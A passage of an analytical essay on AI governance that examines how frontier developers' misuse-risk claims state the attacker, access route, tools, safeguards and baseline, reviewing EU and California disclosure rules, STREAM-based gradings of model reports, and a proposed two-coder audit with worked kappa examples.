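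Anthropic's August 2026 report shows the value of this. In it, the company disclosed the gap in its contractor filters and downgraded its February verdict. California requires a transparency report when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model, so a filter that was off by mistake would not trigger one. The rule on misleading statements would probably have protected the February verdict if Anthropic made it in good faith, but repeating it after discovering the gap would have been much harder to defend. Under the EU Code, such a gap could require an update to the AI Office, but the public might never have heard about it.

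A Risk Report also comes closer than California's list to giving reasons. It has to connect a threat to a safeguard, which is difficult without some idea of the attacker. But the format is Anthropic's own, and the company decides how precisely to describe each attacker and what to redact. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it publishes for California. Its promise to publish Risk Reports may therefore not be among those that SB 53 makes binding, and it could presumably change or drop the format.

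### What a public report can leave out

The table compares the duties with the conditions of a misuse-risk claim. The two European columns apply to companies that signed the Code.

| Condition | EU: report to the AI Office | EU: public summary | California: public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Implied by the rules on scenarios and elicitation, but no description required | Not required | Not required |
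| Harm | Risk scenarios and estimates | High-level results | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Access route and surface | Versions on the market, and assumptions about use | Not required | Intended uses and general restrictions |
| Tools and computing budget | How testers elicited the model, with tools that match expected use | Not required | Not required |
| Safeguards | Full description with limitations, and a comparison with the fully elicited model | High-level description | Summary of steps taken under the framework |
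| Baseline | Human scores where applicable | Not required | Not required |
| Lapse conditions | Required | Not required | Not required |

Europe's public summary is more limited than the table suggests. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. They don't have to publish one for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Readers then have to rely on the earlier model's summary, much as they do with Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

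In California, a large developer might try to meet the whole duty with an invented report like this one, posted on its website with contact details:

> Model X produces text in 40 languages and is intended for general use. We released it on 1 March 2027. Our terms forbid using it to make weapons. We assessed catastrophic risks under our published framework, and the model did not reach our thresholds. An outside firm took part in the biological assessment. We applied the safeguards that our framework requires.

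This mentions every item on the state's list, although the Attorney General could argue that one sentence is too short to summarise an assessment. It doesn't specify whether the tests used novices or virologists, whether the model could search the web, whether it was refusing requests at the time, or what the testers compared it with. The developer can also leave out how many people took part, how uncertain the result is and what would change its conclusion. Developers who follow STREAM would disclose much of this, but the standard is voluntary.

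The developer has less freedom over what it adds, because the rule on misleading statements also covers claims about catastrophic risk that the law does not require.

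## Checking how often published claims state their conditions

The law leaves most of these conditions optional, so readers depend on what developers choose to publish. No study appears to have counted how often misuse-risk claims state their conditions. The closest attempt uses the STREAM standard to grade three model reports from spring 2025, and it covers only their written tests in biology and chemistry.

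### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, including a test's relevance to a threat and how the developer interpreted the results. A report gets 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partially satisfies and 0 points for each it fails. Graders apply most criteria to each test separately.

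Each criterion has a minimum and further details required for full credit. A report must meet the whole minimum to get even half a point. The table compares the criteria with the conditions of a misuse-risk claim.

| Condition | What STREAM asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The type of actor, such as novices or small groups, with the type of agent and the AI ability involved | Money, time and exact training, though its sample answer gives some of these |
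| Access route | Nothing | Everything |
| Tools and budget | Prompts, tools and scaffold; for full credit, also limits on time or tokens | Whether a real attacker would have the same |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get round them; for full credit, also how hard they tried | Whether other surfaces have the same safeguards |
| Baseline | Human scores on the same test, or a reason for leaving them out and another comparison | How well the named attacker would do without the model |

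None of the 28 criteria covers how an attacker would reach the model. One is whether the tested version was the one the developer released. Another calls for a forecast of how the model might improve over the next three to six months, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if its weights will be public. A reader can't tell from either whether a verdict covers the chat app, the API or both.

The omission is understandable, because STREAM was written for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that testers put to a model in the same way regardless of who might later use it. But STREAM also asks developers for an overall conclusion about risk, and that conclusion depends on the access route. Adding the question "Which access routes does this conclusion cover?" would fill the gap.

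STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report itself. A developer that defines "novice" in its safety policy has to repeat the definition in the report. This is strict, but it adds only a sentence or two to the report and saves readers from searching other documents.

STREAM only measures whether readers have enough information to notice a poor test. A developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get every point, so a high score doesn't mean that the tests were good or that the model is safe.

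### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. They chose reports among the most detailed at the time, and they left out human trials and red-teaming, which STREAM does not yet cover.

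Two analysts independently graded most of the tests and wrote down their reasons, though only one did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in a few cases, and sent the grades to the companies for comment. The paper doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed before the meeting, so readers can't tell how much a grade depended on who gave it.

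Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria, presumably because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives (for example, either people or a model can mark the answers). At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least partially, and eight of those fully. No report met the other seven.

These totals are flattering because they combine the best-reported test for each criterion, whichever company ran it. Individual tests did worse:

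| Test | Criteria met at least partially | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The seven unmet criteria included an example question, a detailed account of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The account of elicitation matters most for misuse-risk claims because it covers tools, scaffold and computing budget. The reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for half a point. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have held back details that could help attackers or competitors.

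The paper's text doesn't discuss the grades for threat model and active safeguards, which are in an accompanying figure and spreadsheet. Even with those grades, it would be hard to work out how often developers state each condition. A report must name a type of attacker to get half a point for its threat model. But a report that lists its active safeguards without mentioning whether testers tried to get round them scores zero, the same as a report that omits safeguards entirely. So "16 of 23" can't be read as a rate for any one condition.

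The paper's most striking example is the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions on laboratory problems. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which the model has to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

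The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models already scored about as high as it allowed. The format may not explain the whole difference, though, since OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI also couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the o3 report. Still, anyone who relied on the published scores would have concluded, probably wrongly, that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

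The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its abilities were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

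### Wider and later reviews

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, covers eight developers. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less detail. Epoch AI found nothing published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had tested for biological risk.

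Half of the developers had therefore published no claim to grade. Reed and colleagues could not have found this, because they selected only reports with enough biological detail to compare with STREAM. Their results describe the more open developers in the industry.

Epoch AI also found that the reports left out details that would hardly help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores on a test. It concluded that readers mostly had to take the developers' word for their results, even when the developers were the ones that had shared the most.

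This soon changed for xAI. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) has a section on dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could serve both research and attacks. One sentence in the card specifies that the evaluations cover both the consumer web app and the API, which is more than STREAM calls for on access.

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies in July and likewise found no biological or chemical evaluation from DeepSeek. But it reports both human and AI baselines for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Reed and colleagues found no comparison with human experts. The two groups may have read different documents or counted different things as a baseline. Anyone who grades model reports should quote the passage behind each grade so that others can check it.

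Opinions differ on whether reporting is improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Epoch AI noticed that the biological section of OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting on outside audits has declined, and that developers often mention outside testers without naming them or describing their methods. These observations could all be true, because nobody has tracked the same items in the same companies' reports over several years.

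Two later reviews are useful mainly for their methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies and includes the quotations used for scoring. In one quoted policy, the company commits to mapping threats, including "combinations of actors (if relevant)". That commitment doesn't show that the company's model reports name an attacker, so an audit of policies can't replace an audit of reports.

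*Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, reviewed the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. The checks were simple, such as whether a model card existed and whether it reported any test for such material. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on the subject. Several widely used products, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card. The researchers were able to find the missing cards because they chose the models from popularity rankings. They also warn that a system without a published document may still have safeguards.

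### Designing a small audit

An audit of misuse-risk claims could be just as simple. It needs a list of releases, five questions and two people to answer them.

The list should consist of models that companies released in a fixed period, such as one year, whether or not the companies published a report on them. Starting from published reports would leave out companies that publish none. The auditors should give results by developer as well as by report, because Anthropic has published so many reports in 2026 that it could dominate a simple count.

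Most reports contain several claims, so the auditors should grade each verdict separately. A report may name the attacker for biology and leave it out for cyberattacks. For each verdict, they answer "yes", "partly" or "no" to five questions:

| Does the claim state... | Yes | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| the attacker? | Training, plus money, time or group size | A label or one trait, such as "novice" or "well-resourced" |
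| the access route? | The route or product that the claim covers | A hint, such as "public release" |
| the tools? | The tools, plus a limit on time, tokens or cost | Some mention of tools or limits |
| the safeguards? | Whether they were on or off | Some mention of safeguards, but not whether they were on |
| the baseline? | What the attacker would use without the model | A comparison without the tools; the word "uplift" alone doesn't count |

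Auditors also have to decide which parts of a report to check. Most people read the summary, but the answer may be much further on. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists its capability results first and puts its "Threat Modeling" sections later, after the section on safeguards. The summary line of EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, without specifying an attacker. An auditor who read only the ratings would answer "no" to whether the attacker is specified, but might change that answer after reading the threat-modelling sections.

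It would be best to grade each claim twice, once on the verdict alone and once on the whole document. The difference would show how many conditions developers know but leave out of the verdict, which is the sentence people repeat. Grading whole documents would take much longer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September report, puts that report at more than 200 pages.

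A long description of a test can also distract from a missing condition. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI says it used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, but the quoted passage refers only to helping researchers and doesn't mention an attacker.

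Outside testers sometimes report test conditions that a developer leaves out. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the nonprofit SecureBio specifies that the model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test without Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and that SecureBio tested a helpful-only version. An audit should credit these details to SecureBio, not OpenAI. Two of the people who wrote STREAM work at SecureBio, so its good reporting is unsurprising.

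### Measuring agreement between the two coders

Two people should grade every claim independently, then compare their answers. The share of identical answers can be misleading when one answer is very common. Suppose two graders check whether each of 40 claims states an access route. Both answer "no" for 36 claims, and each answers "yes" for a different two of the remaining four. They agree on 90% of the claims, but never agree that a claim states a route.

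Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example, each coder answers "no" 95% of the time and "yes" 5% of the time. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the claims. Kappa is therefore about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

Now suppose the same coders grade the attacker, and their answers are more varied:

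| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: partly | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| First coder: partly | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| First coder: no | 0 | 2 | 14 |

The coders agree on 30 of 40 claims, or 75%, which is less than before. But chance would produce only about 35% agreement, so kappa is 0.62. Many researchers would accept that figure, although any cut-off is a convention. The table shows no claim that one coder marked "yes" and the other marked "no". Most of the disagreements are about what counts as "partly", so defining that label more clearly would help.

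Before starting, the coders could practise on OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, which is a good choice because it covers all five conditions.

### Six reports from 2026

The table applies the five questions to passages from six reports or releases, chosen to include different kinds of developer. One passage comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Z.ai is both the Chinese developer and the open-weight developer in the table. The grades cover only the words in the second column, so "no" means those words don't state the condition, even if the developer states it elsewhere.

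| Report | Words relied on | Attacker | Access | Tools | Safeguards | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 (June) | "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | "Limited" uplift for those "who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons" | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
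| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July) | "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability", with "a tailored set of safeguards" | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | Expert testers found "a modest capability uplift over web baselines" | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | Could not rule out "high risk" without mitigations; "moderate or lower" with them; centred on the API, where developers can add tools | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
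| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (2026) | US evaluators noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on cyber capability or safeguards | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |

These grades cover six examples and do not estimate how often claims across the industry state their conditions. They come from a single reading, so there is no kappa to report, and a second coder could reasonably change some of them. For example, the experts in Google DeepMind's passage are testers, not attackers, which is a reason to answer "no" instead of "partly". In the Sonnet 5 passage, "otherwise lack the ability" describes what the attackers could do without the model but not which tools they would have.

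Five passages would be too few to give a useful rate even if they had been chosen at random. None of the five gets a "yes" for the attacker, and in a random sample that result would give a 95% interval of 0% to 52% for the true share. An audit would need around 100 claims to measure a share near one half to within about ten percentage points. Because there are so few leading developers, grading every release in a year may be easier than drawing a sample.

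In these passages, each developer leaves out different things. Meta states the access route and safeguards but not the attacker, while Google DeepMind names the web as its baseline but doesn't state the access route. No passage gets more than two "yes" grades, but every condition except the attacker and the tools gets at least one. Developers could improve a good deal just by copying each other, as Reed and colleagues also concluded from their three reports.

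Grading whole documents would produce better results, at least for Anthropic, whose full September report supplied most of the details missing from its verdict. In the Sonnet 5 report, Anthropic immediately follows its claim of "limited" uplift with a note in brackets that it is uncertain how far the model might speed up weapons work by people who already have expertise. Quoting only the claim omits this warning about more capable attackers.

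An audit needs a separate category for developers that publish no claim, such as Z.ai. Recording five "no" answers for Z.ai would make it look the same as a developer that published a claim without stating any of its conditions, and leaving it out would make the industry look more open than it is.

### What nobody has counted

Reed and colleagues graded benchmarks in biology and chemistry, but no comparable count seems to exist for cyber claims. This gap is serious because OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds don't specify an attacker, so the companies' cyber verdicts may omit the attacker more often than their biological ones do.

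Nobody seems to have counted how often developers state the access route either, though it isn't hard to report. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, has a section called "Trust-based access". An audit could start by checking how many other reports have a similar section.

Human uplift trials are also missing from the counts. McCaslin and colleagues offer only provisional advice on reporting them, based on interviews with people who have run them. The advice covers conditions that matter for misuse-risk claims, including how the researchers defined a novice, which models and tools participants had, whether safeguards were on, and how the researchers kept the control group from using AI. There are so few published trials that someone could grade them all against this list in a few days.

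It is also unclear how much stating the conditions changes how readers interpret a claim. A simple experiment could give one group a verdict alone and another group the same verdict with its conditions, then ask both to describe the attacker and decide whether the claim covers a trained team using the API. If answers varied equally in both groups, developers would need to find a better way to write the conditions, not just include more of them.
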